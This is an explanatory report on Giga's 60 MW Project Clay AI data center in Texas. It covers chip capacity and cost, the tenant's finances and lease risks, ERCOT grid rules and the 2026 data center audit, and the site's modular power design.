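Project Clay has room for roughly 14,000 to 31,000 Nvidia AI chips, depending on which generation the tenant buys and whether Giga's 60 MW figure covers only the computing equipment or the whole facility. The chips would probably cost around $2 billion, twice what the tenant will pay Giga in rent over ten years. The tenant has to earn the money for both from its own customers, so Giga's rent depends on how well the tenant's business does.

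### How many chips fit in 60 megawatts

Giga hasn't said whose chips the tenant will install. Nvidia is the most likely supplier because it leads the market. It sells its main AI systems as complete racks, which are easy to count.

Nvidia's flagship rack in mid-2026 was the GB300 NVL72. It contains 72 GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculations in AI. Lenovo Press' *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI* gives its power use as 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155. At a round 140 kilowatts per rack, the calculation is:

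1. 60 MW is 60,000 kilowatts.
2. 60,000 divided by 140 is about 430 racks.
3. 430 racks with 72 chips each hold about 31,000 chips.

By spring 2027, when Giga expects the site to be ready, the tenant may prefer Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Shipments were beginning in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. The new rack also holds 72 chips but draws far more power. The server maker Supermicro plans for 227 kilowatts per rack in its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, and its rival GIGABYTE allows for up to 240 in its specification, *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*.

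| Rack | If 60 MW is IT load | If 60 MW is facility load (46 MW of IT load) |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, at 140 kW | 430 racks, 31,000 chips | 330 racks, 24,000 chips |
| Vera Rubin, at 227 kW | 260 racks, 19,000 chips | 200 racks, 14,500 chips |

卜's Chinese news article *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that racks use about 78 percent of an AI data center's power. At that share, about 47 MW of a 60 MW facility load would reach the racks, which supports the 46 MW in the table.

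The table slightly overstates what the site can run, because it assigns all the IT load to Nvidia's racks and leaves none for separate storage and networking equipment. Supermicro fits 1,152 Vera Rubin chips into a 5 MW block, so 60 MW would hold only about 13,800 chips at that density.

Nvidia advertises a much higher figure of 40,000 Vera Rubin chips per 100 MW, or 24,000 in 60 MW. That works out to 180 kilowatts per rack, well below what the two server makers plan for. The figure depends on an Nvidia setup called MaxLPS, which presumably relies on racks seldom all drawing full power at once.

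By Bernstein's figures, a Vera Rubin rack does 3.5 times as many calculations per second as a rack from the previous generation. Even with 40 percent fewer racks, the tenant would get about twice the computing from the same 60 MW.

### What the chips cost

The best evidence on GB300 prices comes from recent purchase orders. Small orders cost just under $5 million a rack, according to Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026). Morgan Stanley estimates that hyperscalers pay about $4 million for a GB300 rack and $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Bernstein puts a Vera Rubin rack at $9.1 million because it expects memory to cost much more by 2027.

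| Rack | Price per rack | Total for 60 MW of IT load | Total for 46 MW of IT load |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | $4–5 million | $1.7–2.1 billion | $1.3–1.6 billion |
| Vera Rubin | $7.8–9.1 million | $2.1–2.4 billion | $1.6–1.8 billion |

A neocloud without a hyperscaler's buying power would probably pay prices near the top of these ranges. It would also pay for installation and networking, which add about $700,000 to each GB300 rack, by Data Gravity's estimate.

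Whichever rack it chooses, the tenant will probably spend more on its first set of chips than on ten years of rent.

### How the tenant makes its money

A neocloud spends most of its money before it earns any, borrowing or selling shares to buy chips and then recovering the cost over several years by renting them out. Its customers may be AI developers, ordinary businesses or even hyperscalers that have run short of computing capacity.

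IREN, a neocloud that also began in Bitcoin mining, has published figures for a contract that uses the same amount of power as Project Clay. In May 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay IREN $3.4 billion over five years for computing from 60 MW of data centers in Childress, Texas (Bacudo, 2026, *IREN signs GBP £3.4 billion AI cloud deal with NVIDIA*). IREN then agreed to buy the hardware, including servers, storage and networking, from Dell for about $1.6 billion, according to Quiver Quantitative's *IREN Limited has agreed to purchase $1.6 billion in Dell Blackwell systems*.

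IREN also has a larger contract with Microsoft. TechInformed reports that the contract is worth about $9.7 billion over five years for about 200 MW of IT load, and that IREN agreed to buy $5.8 billion of equipment from Dell.

IREN owns its data centers, so it pays no rent on them. The table shows estimated earnings for a tenant with similar contracts at Project Clay, after paying Giga's rent and buying electricity at the illustrative $50 per megawatt-hour used earlier. The estimate spreads the cost of the hardware over five years, the length of both contracts.

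| Per year | Terms of the Nvidia contract | Terms of the Microsoft contract, scaled to 60 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $680 million | $582 million |
| Hardware | $320 million | $348 million |
| Rent | $100 million | $100 million |
| Electricity | $26 million | $26 million |
| Left for interest, staff and profit | $234 million | $108 million |

The rent is only 15 to 17 percent of revenue. Hardware costs more than three times as much, and the tenant also has to pay interest on any loans used to buy it. If the tenant borrowed the full price at 10 percent, a rate chosen only for illustration, the first year's interest would be $160 million on the Nvidia terms, leaving a modest profit, and $174 million on the Microsoft terms, leaving a loss.

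Microsoft reduces this problem for IREN by paying 20 percent of each stage of the contract in advance. On the full $9.7 billion, that is about $1.9 billion, or a third of the hardware bill. IREN also plans to sell up to $6 billion of shares to help pay for chips and data centers, according to Capital Brief's *IREN buys 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, to raise $8.5b in equity*. A smaller neocloud may have neither option, and would then depend much more on lenders.

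A tenant without long contracts also risks having idle chips, and it owes the same rent whether or not customers use them. Data Gravity calculates that a GB300 chip costs its owner $2.56 per hour of customer use if it is in use 90 percent of the time, and $3.84 if it is in use 60 percent of the time.

### How long the chips will earn money

Both of IREN's contracts last five years. If Project Clay's tenant also has five-year contracts, they will cover only the first half of its lease, and the tenant will still owe Giga about $500 million for the second half.

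Cloud companies disagree about how long AI chips stay useful. Data Gravity reports that Microsoft, Google and Oracle spread the cost of AI servers over four to six years in their accounts, Amazon over four to five, and the neocloud CoreWeave over six. Installing 430 GB300 racks would cost about $2.4 billion, which is roughly $600 million a year over four years or $400 million a year over six. The $200 million difference is twice the annual rent.

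The argument for a long chip life is that old chips keep working and customers keep renting them while computing is scarce. In August 2026, Data Gravity found the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, listed at around $10.50 per chip-hour, several times what a GB300 costs to run. But customers who commit to long contracts pay much less, and the GB200 was still fairly new, so its listed price is weak evidence of what a six-year-old chip would rent for.

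Chips may have a short useful life because each new generation makes the old one less competitive. Data Gravity assumes five years but accepts that rental prices fall with each generation, so a chip earns most of its money early. Nvidia, which sells the chips, claims from a test of a single AI model that Vera Rubin can produce AI output at a tenth of the GB200's cost. Bernstein's figures suggest a smaller improvement, with Vera Rubin doing 3.5 times the calculations of a GB300 rack for somewhat under twice the price, or about double per dollar.

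How far prices fall matters more to Giga than the accounting does. Once the tenant has bought its chips, it can't recover most of that money by switching them off, so it should keep running them and paying rent as long as their revenue exceeds the cost of rent and electricity. At Project Clay, with 31,000 chips in use 80 percent of the time, that cost is about 58 cents per chip-hour. Data Gravity's full cost, including the hardware, is $2.88 per chip-hour.

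Suppose the tenant starts by charging $2.88. If competition from newer chips halves the price to $1.44, the tenant loses money on its hardware but can still easily pay Giga. If the price falls 90%, to 29 cents, the tenant would be better off switching the chips off. Staff and repairs would raise the break-even point a little, but the rent looks fairly safe against an ordinary fall in prices.

The rent is less safe later in the lease. Even if the chips last six years, they will reach the end of their life in 2033, four years before the lease ends. The tenant would then have to run very old hardware or persuade lenders to finance another $2 billion or so of chips.

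A late building could cause trouble much sooner. IREN pays Dell after the hardware ships, whether or not it is earning money yet. A tenant on similar terms could owe about $2 billion for chips it has nowhere to plug in. On Data Gravity's figures, 430 installed GB300 racks lose about $41 million in value a month, and on the terms of IREN's Nvidia contract, the tenant would also miss out on $57 million a month in revenue. It could also lose its place in the queue for chips. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, has said the company considers whether customers are physically ready to install servers when it decides who gets chips, according to 鲍's *媒体实探英伟达Rubin*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information.

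### How landlords and lenders protect themselves

A landlord's simplest protection is a deposit or a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the tenant doesn't. Either gives the landlord money quickly, but rarely enough to replace the rent from a long lease. At Project Clay, a deposit of one year's rent would be $100 million, which would cover a tenth of the lease's value.

A parent guarantee can cover much more. Companies often sign large contracts through subsidiaries that own very little, so a landlord may have no claim on the parent's money unless the parent has promised to pay. IREN, for example, unconditionally guaranteed its subsidiary's obligations under the $5.8 billion purchase of equipment from Dell. A guarantee of rent works the same way. Dell was due to deliver the equipment in stages from March 2026, and in May IREN still expected an average of $1.9 billion a year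 from the Microsoft contract that the equipment serves.

If the parent is weak too, a landlord may want a promise from a larger company outside the tenant's group. Nvidia's support for the financing of OpenAI's Ohio campus is broadly of this kind. Nvidia's link to IREN gives a landlord less security. Nvidia has the right to buy up to 30 million IREN shares at $70 each, which would bring IREN $2.1 billion, but it doesn't have to buy any, and it is unlikely to if IREN gets into trouble and its shares fall below $70.

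These promises matter most if the tenant goes bankrupt. US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company abandon a lease. It also limits the landlord's claim for future rent to one year's worth or 15 percent of the remaining term, whichever is greater, with a maximum of three years. If Giga's tenant went bankrupt after three years, with $700 million of rent still to come, Giga could claim only about $105 million and might recover less. A guarantor that is still solvent would normally owe the full amount.

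None of these protections is public for Project Clay, and Bacudo mentions no deposit, guarantee or backer in her account of the lease. Landlords often keep such terms private, so Giga may well have obtained some of them. But it hasn't offered even an assurance about its tenant's credit quality, which Hut 8 gave for its own unnamed tenant.

Giga's lenders, if it has any, will have examined these terms closely. In a typical project loan, the separate company that holds the site borrows the money and repays it from the rent. The lender takes a mortgage on the site and the right to collect the rent if the borrower defaults. It also wants the rent to exceed the loan payments by enough that a small problem doesn't cause a default.

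If lenders required Giga's $100 million a year to exceed its loan payments by 30 percent, which is plausible, Giga could pay them about $77 million a year. Over ten years, that would repay a loan of about $570 million at Fleet's rate of 5.875 percent, or about $490 million at 9 percent. Either loan would cover the $384 million in the state record. If the site costs $600 million to $720 million, Giga would need another $30 million to $230 million from other sources. That could be difficult to find, since Giga had raised only $3.4 million from investors when it spoke to The Information.

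Giga's last protection is that it can look for another tenant for the building. Finding one would probably be easy in the 2026 market. Little space is vacant, and Data Gravity cites an average price of about $196 per kilowatt-month for large blocks of data center space in North America, well above Giga's $139. But a neocloud is most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak, and Giga would then compete with other landlords for fewer tenants.

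Suppose the tenant leaves after three years, the site stands empty for a year, and a new tenant then pays 30 percent less. Giga would collect $420 million in the seven years after the first tenant left, instead of the $700 million it expected. The new rent of $70 million a year would still cover the loan payments of about $52 million a year if Giga had borrowed $384 million at Fleet's rate, but not the $97 million a year it would owe if it had borrowed $720 million.

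## Where the 60 megawatts of electricity come from

Project Clay will take its electricity from the main Texas grid through Farmers Electric, a customer-owned cooperative. Giga says the site will use spare capacity that Farmers already has. That may be true of the local wires, but power plants will still have to generate another 60 MW whenever the data center runs at full power, including on the hottest evenings of the summer.

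At 60 MW, the site is also small enough to go ahead with its grid connection. Texas applies its strictest grid rules to customers of 75 MW or more, and since August 2026 the state has delayed connections for data centers that large.

### From the power plant to the fence

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages a grid that serves about 90 percent of the state, according to Compute Law Blog. It balances supply and demand and runs the wholesale market, but it owns no power plants or lines. The Public Utility Commission (PUC), a state regulator, oversees it.

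Electricity for Project Clay will pass through equipment with several different owners:

1. Power plants across Texas, which belong to many competing companies and some cooperatives, generate the electricity.
2. Transmission lines carry it at high voltage. Regulated companies such as Oncor own most of the lines around Dallas, and cooperatives own some.
3. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage. Farmers or its wholesale supplier probably owns the substation.
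4. Local distribution lines carry the power to the site. Giga calls its own lines "dedicated feeds". A utility normally owns the lines up to the customer's meter, even if the customer paid for them.
5. Giga's own equipment takes over inside the fence.

Giga hasn't said which substation will serve the site or at what voltage.

Farmers gets its power from Rayburn Electric Cooperative, based in Rockwall, just west of Hunt County. MEXC's *Texas Co-op Takes First Step Into Data Center Market* reports that Rayburn supplies four member cooperatives and was negotiating to supply its first data center, which at 400 MW would be nearly seven times the size of Project Clay. Rayburn also has a state loan to build a 570 MW gas plant in Sherman, according to Hoodline (2026). Project Clay would use the equivalent of about a tenth of that plant's output, but nothing suggests that Rayburn is building it for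 Giga.

In most of Texas, customers can choose which company sells them electricity. Cooperatives can opt out of that competition, and nearly all do, so the site will probably have to buy its power from Farmers.

### Is the capacity really spare?

Giga Energy tells residents that BT Gateway will run on "existing, unused capacity from Farmers Electric". Giga is the only source for this claim so far. Farmers doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the site, although it may have discussed the project with its members.

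"Capacity" could mean spare room on the grid serving the site. Any such room must be at the substation or on the transmission lines that feed it, because 60 MW is a lot for a rural cooperative's distribution lines. A distribution line carrying 600 amps, a common limit, delivers about 13 MW at 12.5 kilovolts or 26 MW at 25 kilovolts, so Project Clay would need three to five such lines to itself, which fits Giga's plan for dedicated feeds. Utilities build substations with future growth in mind, so some have years of spare capacity. But Giga says that delivering the power requires local grid upgrades, so the existing network evidently can't serve the site as it stands.

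Some unused capacity is a reserve in case equipment fails. Suppose a substation has two transformers that can each carry 60 MW, and the surrounding homes and businesses use 60 MW in total. Half the capacity is idle, but if one transformer fails, the other can still supply everyone. If a data center used the idle half, a single failure would leave the substation 60 MW short. An engineering study by Farmers would show whether the capacity is spare, but neither Farmers nor Giga seems to have published one.

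Giga could also mean that Farmers or Rayburn has arranged to buy more power than its customers need. Rayburn might then not have to sign new supply contracts for Project Clay. But Rayburn could otherwise have sold the surplus on the wholesale market, and the buyers would have to get power elsewhere.

On either meaning, the site adds to demand on the ERCOT grid. Supply has to match demand from second to second, so when Project Clay draws 60 MW, power plants or batteries have to deliver 60 MW more, plus a little to cover line losses. That is easy on a mild night, when many plants are idle, but much harder on a hot evening, when solar output has fallen and air conditioners are still running.

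Bitcoin mines often shut down when electricity demand peaks to avoid high prices, but an AI cloud can't easily do the same. Giga says its backup generators are only for emergencies and maintenance, so they won't routinely replace grid power at those times. Project Clay will probably draw close to its full load even when the grid is most strained.

Project Clay's 60 MW would add only 0.07 percent to ERCOT's August 2023 peak, which ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* gives as 85,508 MW. But in April 2026, ERCOT's list of planned data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 to 75 MW had 157 entries totaling 8,766 MW (ERCOT, 2026). They average 56 MW, so Project Clay is typical in size, and together they would add about 10 percent to the 2023 peak.

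The campus will consume as much power as 15,000 homes, or 250 homes per megawatt. Some reports mistakenly say it will provide enough power for that many homes.

The comparison understates the site's use over a whole year, because homes use far less power on a spring night than on an August afternoon, while a data center runs around the clock. A typical Texas home uses roughly 14 megawatt-hours a year, so Project Clay, running at 60 MW all year, would use the same amount of electricity as about 37,000 homes.

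### The 75-megawatt threshold

Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, is the basis for Texas's rules on large loads. According to Compute Law Blog, it applies when a customer wants a new or expanded connection that would bring a single site's total load above 75 MW. The PUC can set a lower threshold if it thinks one is necessary.

The law requires these customers to make disclosures and to cut their electricity use when the grid is short of power, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. ERCOT's rules require large-load developers to disclose any similar requests for power they have made, along with details of their backup generators and power purchases. These disclosures help ERCOT work out which projects are real, since a developer may ask for power at several sites and build on only one.

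ERCOT needs this information because requests have grown so much. Compute Law Blog puts the queue of large loads at 63 gigawatts in December 2024 and 410 gigawatts in March 2026. By late July it had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, though nobody expects developers to build every project in the queue.

ERCOT used to study projects individually, under a system that ABC13 says was meant for a queue of 40 to 50. That approach doesn't work with hundreds of projects, because each study depends on assumptions about which other projects will go ahead, and every new request can make earlier results wrong.

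Batch Zero is ERCOT's attempt to fix this by studying the waiting projects together. It sorts large loads into three groups:

- Base loads are far enough along that ERCOT treats them as settled when it studies the rest.
- Studied loads are credible but need ERCOT to work out how much power the grid can give them in each year from 2028 to 2032.
- The remaining projects don't qualify and have to wait for a later batch. ERCOT expected to open applications for the next one in summer 2027.

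Depending on the route in, developers may have to show that they control the land, have ordered equipment, and have a customer and a building contractor. They may also have to put up financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, according to *Around the Grid*, a presentation by lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw (Bull, Cottrell and colleagues, 2026). About 205 gigawatts of requests, less than half the queue, had preliminarily qualified by 28 July. ERCOT also requires technical models, and only about 18 percent of the 290 it had reviewed by August were acceptable the first time.

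A site that draws 60 MW avoids nearly all of this. ERCOT calls it a "medium load", meaning at least 25 MW but less than 75 MW.

| Requirement | 75 MW or more | 25 MW to under 75 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 6 disclosure and curtailment duties | Yes | No, unless the PUC lowers the threshold |
| Batch Zero study | Yes | No |
| ERCOT's approval before switching on | Yes, paused for data centers since August 2026 | No, the local utility decides |
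| State review of community impact | Yes, if in Batch Zero and not yet running | Yes, if not yet running |
| Utility's own engineering and payment terms | Yes | Yes |

The main benefit is time, because a studied load can't receive an allocation from Batch Zero for any year before 2028, while Giga expects Project Clay to be ready in spring 2027. Bull and colleagues tell developers that a credible route to power is often worth more than the most attractive land. A neocloud that needed power quickly might therefore accept a smaller site from a less experienced landlord.

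Giga hasn't said that the threshold influenced the project's size. It may have chosen 60 MW because that was what Farmers could supply or what the tenant wanted.

Project Clay could still exceed the threshold if the 60 MW is IT load. At Fleet's ratio of 1.15, the site would draw 69 MW and stay below the threshold. At the middle ratio of 1.3, it would draw 78 MW, and Giga would need ERCOT's approval to switch the site on.

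Giga's schedule suggests that the site is below 75 MW. In November, more than three months after ERCOT stopped approving larger data centers, the company was still promising to open in the spring. ERCOT counted 17 large loads that might switch on in the second quarter of 2027, but they average about 400 MW, so Project Clay is unlikely to be one of them. A site below 75 MW makes it slightly more likely that 60 MW is the whole facility's load, although 60 MW of IT load with unusually efficient cooling could also stay under 75 MW.

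Senate Bill 6's large-load threshold applies to a site's total load, including expansions. If Project Clay draws 60 MW, adding more than 15 MW would make the whole campus a large load. The tenant could then face delays in getting more space there, even if Giga had the land.

### The governor's audit and the pause on connections

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the PUC and ERCOT to audit data centers seeking to connect to the grid. He said no project could move forward until the audit was complete, and that the state would refuse to connect any project that failed to comply. Abbott said the audit was necessary because some data centers had not answered an earlier PUC survey of their water and power use (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*).

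Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists what the agencies had to find out about each project:

- the tax breaks and other public money it receives or expects;
- its annual and peak electricity use, and whether it will generate any of its own power;
- its water use and cooling system;
- its plans to limit noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors;
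- who owns and controls it.

The order seemed to cover every data center in the queue, whatever its size. That would have been a serious problem for Giga, which had started work in Hunt County only the month before.

ERCOT applied the pause more narrowly. On the day of the order, it stopped approving connections for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more, paused the Batch Zero study and delayed the final sorting of projects into its three groups. ERCOT told the PUC in a 20 August presentation that the pause did not affect medium loads, because they aren't part of Batch Zero. They can still connect under the normal process of their local utility, which for Project Clay is Farmers.

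The pause affected larger projects. ERCOT had 17 large loads, with a combined peak demand of about 6.6 gigawatts, that needed only its final permission to switch on. A tenant with chips on order for one of those sites could face the kind of expensive delay described earlier for Project Clay.

ERCOT split the audit into two reviews. One checks whether the large loads in Batch Zero meet the entry requirements, and ERCOT will disqualify any that fail or don't respond. The other, the community impact review, covers planned data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 MW or more, including medium loads. BT Gateway is large enough for the second review under any interpretation of the 60 MW figure, and it wasn't running when the review began, so Farmers should have received a request for information about the site if it had told ERCOT about the project.

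The consequences for Giga of not answering are less clear. A medium load has no place in Batch Zero to lose, and ERCOT's presentation mentions no equivalent penalty. It says only that a confidential version of the report will name the projects that didn't respond. But Abbott's order called for the state to deny connections to projects that don't comply, so ignoring the request would be risky.

The PUC approved ERCOT's changes to the Batch Zero deadlines on 20 August. In September, ERCOT prepared to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). That number is consistent with ERCOT's count of 250 to 300 large projects and 157 medium ones. ERCOT published its community impact questions on 18 September.

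ERCOT aims to file both reports by 10 December 2026, a week before the PUC is due to meet. Even if it does, the large projects will have to wait longer for their study. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) quotes Chad Seely, ERCOT's general counsel, as saying that the study would miss its 9 April 2027 deadline. Seely had no new date.

The law firm Pillsbury argues that Texas is making data center developers prove their projects are ready, not halting development. That fairly describes the rules for large loads, although the 17 finished projects still couldn't switch on. Medium loads face much less scrutiny. This could change, since Governor-elect Hinojosa campaigned on an "immediate moratorium on data centers", according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026).

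### Who pays for the grid

Giga tells residents that it is "investing in" the site's power lines and grid upgrades, but it doesn't say how much it is spending or whether it is covering the whole cost.

When a line serves a single customer, the utility usually asks that customer to pay some or all of the construction cost in advance, which is called a contribution in aid of construction. Farmers hasn't published its terms for Giga, but CoServ, another Texas cooperative, which serves an area north of Dallas, says in *Data Centers* that it would make sure a data center appropriately funded the cost of serving it. A cooperative can't easily protect its members by turning data centers away, because it has to provide service without discrimination, according to Texas Co-op Power's *How Big Country EC Manages Large Power Requests*.

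Shared equipment is a bigger risk for other customers. Suppose Farmers spent $10 million of its own money on a larger substation and planned to recover it evenly over 30 years. If the data center closed after its ten-year lease, about $6.7 million would still be unrecovered, and the cooperative's members would have to pay it unless another customer took the capacity. Farmers can guard against this by requiring a minimum monthly bill or a letter of credit, and Bull and colleagues expect large customers to face such requirements.

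Texas has traditionally pooled the cost of transmission lines across the whole ERCOT grid and divided it among utilities according to how much power their customers use at the moment of peak demand in each month from June through September. At an illustrative rate of $70 a year per kilowatt of peak demand, Project Clay's share would be $4.2 million a year.

This method can lower or raise other customers' bills. If the site needs no new transmission lines, its $4.2 million helps pay for existing ones, and everyone else pays slightly less. Assuming transmission owners collect about 10 percent of a line's construction cost each year, other customers would pay more only if Project Clay required more than about $42 million of new transmission. If Giga's claim about unused capacity is true of the transmission lines as well as the local ones, other Texans could benefit a little from the project.

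The method also has a well-known loophole. A customer that switches off during the four peaks can avoid most of its share, and everyone else has to make up the difference. Bitcoin miners are well placed to do this, but Project Clay's tenant probably isn't, for the same reasons it is likely to keep running on hot evenings. Senate Bill 6 required the PUC to review the method, and according to Bull and colleagues, new rules for dividing these costs were among the measures under way in August.

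Data centers can also raise the price other customers pay for electricity. When demand rises, ERCOT has to call on more expensive plants, and the price goes up for everyone buying on the wholesale market at that moment. A single 60 MW site would barely change the price most of the time, but dozens of them could raise it noticeably, especially if developers build data centers faster than power plants.

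Developers argue that data centers pay for their own connections and bring steady revenue that helps cover the grid's fixed costs. Several have also tried to show that they will accept stricter terms. Patel (2026) reports in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* that Skybox Datacenters and the Bitcoin miner Mara were among the companies that committed to Abbott's standards for the industry. Giga lists Mara as a customer under its old name, Marathon Digital.

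Consumer advocates generally reply that a developer may pay for its own connection while other customers help pay for the transmission lines, new power plants and longer-lasting equipment that the connection makes necessary. Households also have less bargaining power than a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars, and they can't see the contracts. The advocates have a point about secrecy at Project Clay, since Giga and Farmers could answer much of the criticism by publishing the cost of the upgrades and Giga's share of it.

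On 10 June, before ordering the audit, Abbott told the PUC to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). Six weeks later, he released the agencies' response and promised that "residential ratepayers will not foot the bill for this industry's growth".

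Keeping that promise will partly depend on the legislature, which meets in January 2027. Bull and colleagues stress that the plan to make data centers fund infrastructure and add generating capacity was only a priority for that session, with the thresholds and exceptions undecided. If lawmakers use the existing 75 MW threshold, the new requirements probably won't apply to Project Clay. If they choose 25 MW, as ERCOT did for the community impact review, whether the requirements apply may depend on whether lawmakers exempt sites already under construction.

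## Factory-built modules and the eight-month schedule

Giga plans to finish Project Clay in less than eight months by making most of the electrical and computing equipment in factories while contractors prepare the land. This method can save several months, but Giga has never finished a GigaBase data center, and the schedule leaves little time to fix problems with the grid connection or the final tests. Giga's promise to be ready in spring 2027 is easier to believe because spring ends in late June, almost a year after work began.

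### From the power line to the rack

Giga hasn't published a layout for Project Clay, but its product pages describe the standard GigaBase modules in some detail.

Utility power first reaches the switchgear module, at 24,900 or 35,000 volts. The module has two incoming lines and ten outgoing circuits, each with a breaker that cuts the power during a fault. At the 600-amp limit used earlier, one incoming line can carry about 26 MW at the lower voltage or 36 MW at the higher one. Project Clay would therefore need more than one switchgear module if Giga wants each line to have a backup.

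The next module, the power skid, combines a transformer that lowers the voltage with a switchboard that distributes the power. Giga rates the transformer at 3.6 megavolt-amperes (MVA), which translates to slightly less than 3.6 MW for computers. The switchboard can carry 5,000 amps. Giga doesn't give its voltage, but at 415 volts, which is common in data centers, 5,000 amps would come to 3.6 MVA, matching the transformer's rating.

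The power then passes through a 3.0 MW battery unit, which Giga calls the UPS (uninterruptible power supply) E-House. If the grid fails, its lithium-ion batteries keep the computers running until the generators start, which usually takes less than a minute. Giga doesn't say how long the batteries last.

A 3.3 MW diesel generator takes over from the batteries. Giga's product pages list enough fuel for 24 hours, but *An introduction to Giga's turnkey data center solutions* (O'Neal, 2026) lists enough for about 48 hours at full load. Giga may offer two fuel tank sizes, and it hasn't specified which Project Clay will have.

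The last module is the GigaPod, the 45-foot unit that holds the computers. According to *GigaPod* (Sandhu, 2026), power runs along an overhead track, a cable drops from the track to each rack, and cooling water runs under a raised floor. Two pumping units send the water to the racks, and a wall of fans removes the heat that escapes into the air. O'Neal puts the capacity at 20 to 22 racks, about what fits in a 45-foot row if each rack is two feet wide. At Project Clay, the pods will presumably stand inside the metal building, since Giga Energy describes its computing modules as units that "drop into data center halls".

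Giga gives three power ratings for the pod. O'Neal gives 1.4 MW, Sandhu gives both 1.4 and 1.7 MW in the same article, and Giga Energy's *Rack-ready AI compute pod* gives "up to 1.9 megawatts". The lowest figure fits the rest of the design best, because six 1.4 MW pods make 8.4 MW, the size of Giga's standard building block. The higher figures may be the maximum a single pod can handle.

Seven blocks would have 42 pods and 58.8 MW of IT load. A 1.4 MW pod could power ten of Nvidia's GB300 racks at 140 kW each, so 42 pods could power 420, close to the earlier estimate of 430. Each pod could power only six of the newer Vera Rubin racks, for a total of 252. Either way, a pod would run out of power long before floor space. These totals are calculated from the published design, and Giga hasn't disclosed how many blocks or pods the site will have.

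### Four power trains doing the work of three

Each 8.4 MW block gets its electricity from four "power trains". A train is a complete path to the computers, with its own transformer, battery unit and generator. Any three trains can run the whole block, so the computers stay on if one fails. Engineers call this 4N/3 redundancy because the site has four-thirds of the capacity the computers need (N).

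The battery units set the limit, at 3 MW per train:

1. Four trains can supply 12 MW in total.
2. Any three can supply 9 MW, so the computers must never need more than that.
3. When all four are working, a 9 MW load puts 2.25 MW on each, or 75 percent of its capacity.
4. Giga's block is slightly smaller, at 8.4 MW, so each train normally carries 2.1 MW, or 70 percent. If one fails, the other three carry 2.8 MW each, or 93 percent.

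The usual alternative for a very reliable data center is full duplication, called 2N, in which two complete systems can each carry the full load. *Data Center Design Considerations* (Vieira, 2017) also describes a middle option, 3N/2, in which three systems share a load that two could carry.

| Arrangement | Trains for a 9 MW load | Total capacity | Normal load on each train |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spare | Three of 3 MW | 9 MW | 100% |
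| 4N/3 (GigaBase) | Four of 3 MW | 12 MW | 75% |
| 3N/2 | Three of 4.5 MW | 13.5 MW | 67% |
| 2N (full duplication) | Six of 3 MW | 18 MW | 50% |

Across seven blocks, Giga would need 28 trains instead of the 42 required for full duplication. That saves 14 transformers, 14 battery units and 14 generators. *Comparing UPS System Design Configurations*, a paper by McCarthy and Avelar from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, estimates that a data center with this general type of redundancy costs about 30 percent less than one with full duplication. The paper's prices are for much less powerful racks than Nvidia's, so only the ratio is useful here. The paper ranks the arrangement second of five for reliability, behind full duplication.

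The drawback is that 4N/3 only works if the load is balanced correctly. Server racks commonly have two power feeds, so each rack can draw on two trains and keep running if either fails. There are six ways to pair four trains. If Giga puts a sixth of the block's load, 1.4 MW, on each pair, each train carries 2.1 MW, which is half the load of the three pairs it belongs to. If train A then fails, trains B, C and D each take on another 0.7 MW and stay within their limits.

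Suppose an installer uses only two of the six pairs, A with B and C with D. Each train still carries 2.1 MW, so nothing looks wrong in normal use. But if A fails, B has to supply all 4.2 MW on that pair, 40 percent more than it can handle. B would then overload, and half the block would lose power.

Fluegeman, in *2(N+1) and 3N/2 Redundancy*, warns about this problem and suggests that a 4N/3 system may be less reliable than one with no redundancy, because it has so many parts that can fail. Vieira also thinks a fourth train makes operator mistakes more likely. Both wrote about a decade ago, and Fluegeman accepts that modern monitoring software can manage the complexity. Giga may have an advantage because it wires identical pods in a factory and can check the balance before they leave, but a mistake in the standard design would appear in every pod.

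A second failure in the same block would leave two trains, which could supply only 6 MW, so the tenant would have to shut down at least 2.4 MW of computers. The block also has no spare whenever technicians take a train offline for maintenance. McCarthy and Avelar estimate that routine work on a battery system takes two to four hours, at least once a year. With four trains, that adds up to 8 to 16 hours a year when one failure could force a partial shutdown.

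The generators' capacity also suggests a limit on how much power the whole site will draw. Three of a block's four generators can supply 9.9 MW. If those three must run both the computers and the chillers when the fourth is out of action, each block can draw at most 9.9 MW. Six blocks would then draw up to 59.4 MW and seven up to 69.3 MW, both below the 75 MW threshold for large loads. This limit doesn't apply if the chillers have their own generators, which is unclear from Giga's pages.

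### What the factory can speed up

Giga saves time mainly by doing two jobs at once. Its standard plan has four stages:

- Months 0 to 2: engineers design the site.
- Months 1 to 6: contractors grade the land, arrange the grid connection and put up the building while Giga's factories make and test the modules.
- Months 6 to 9: workers install the modules and connect them.
- Month 9: the site receives power.

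If Giga finished each job before starting the next, and manufacturing took the full five months, the work would take about 15 months: two for design, five for the site, five for the modules and three for installation. Overlapping the jobs saves six months.

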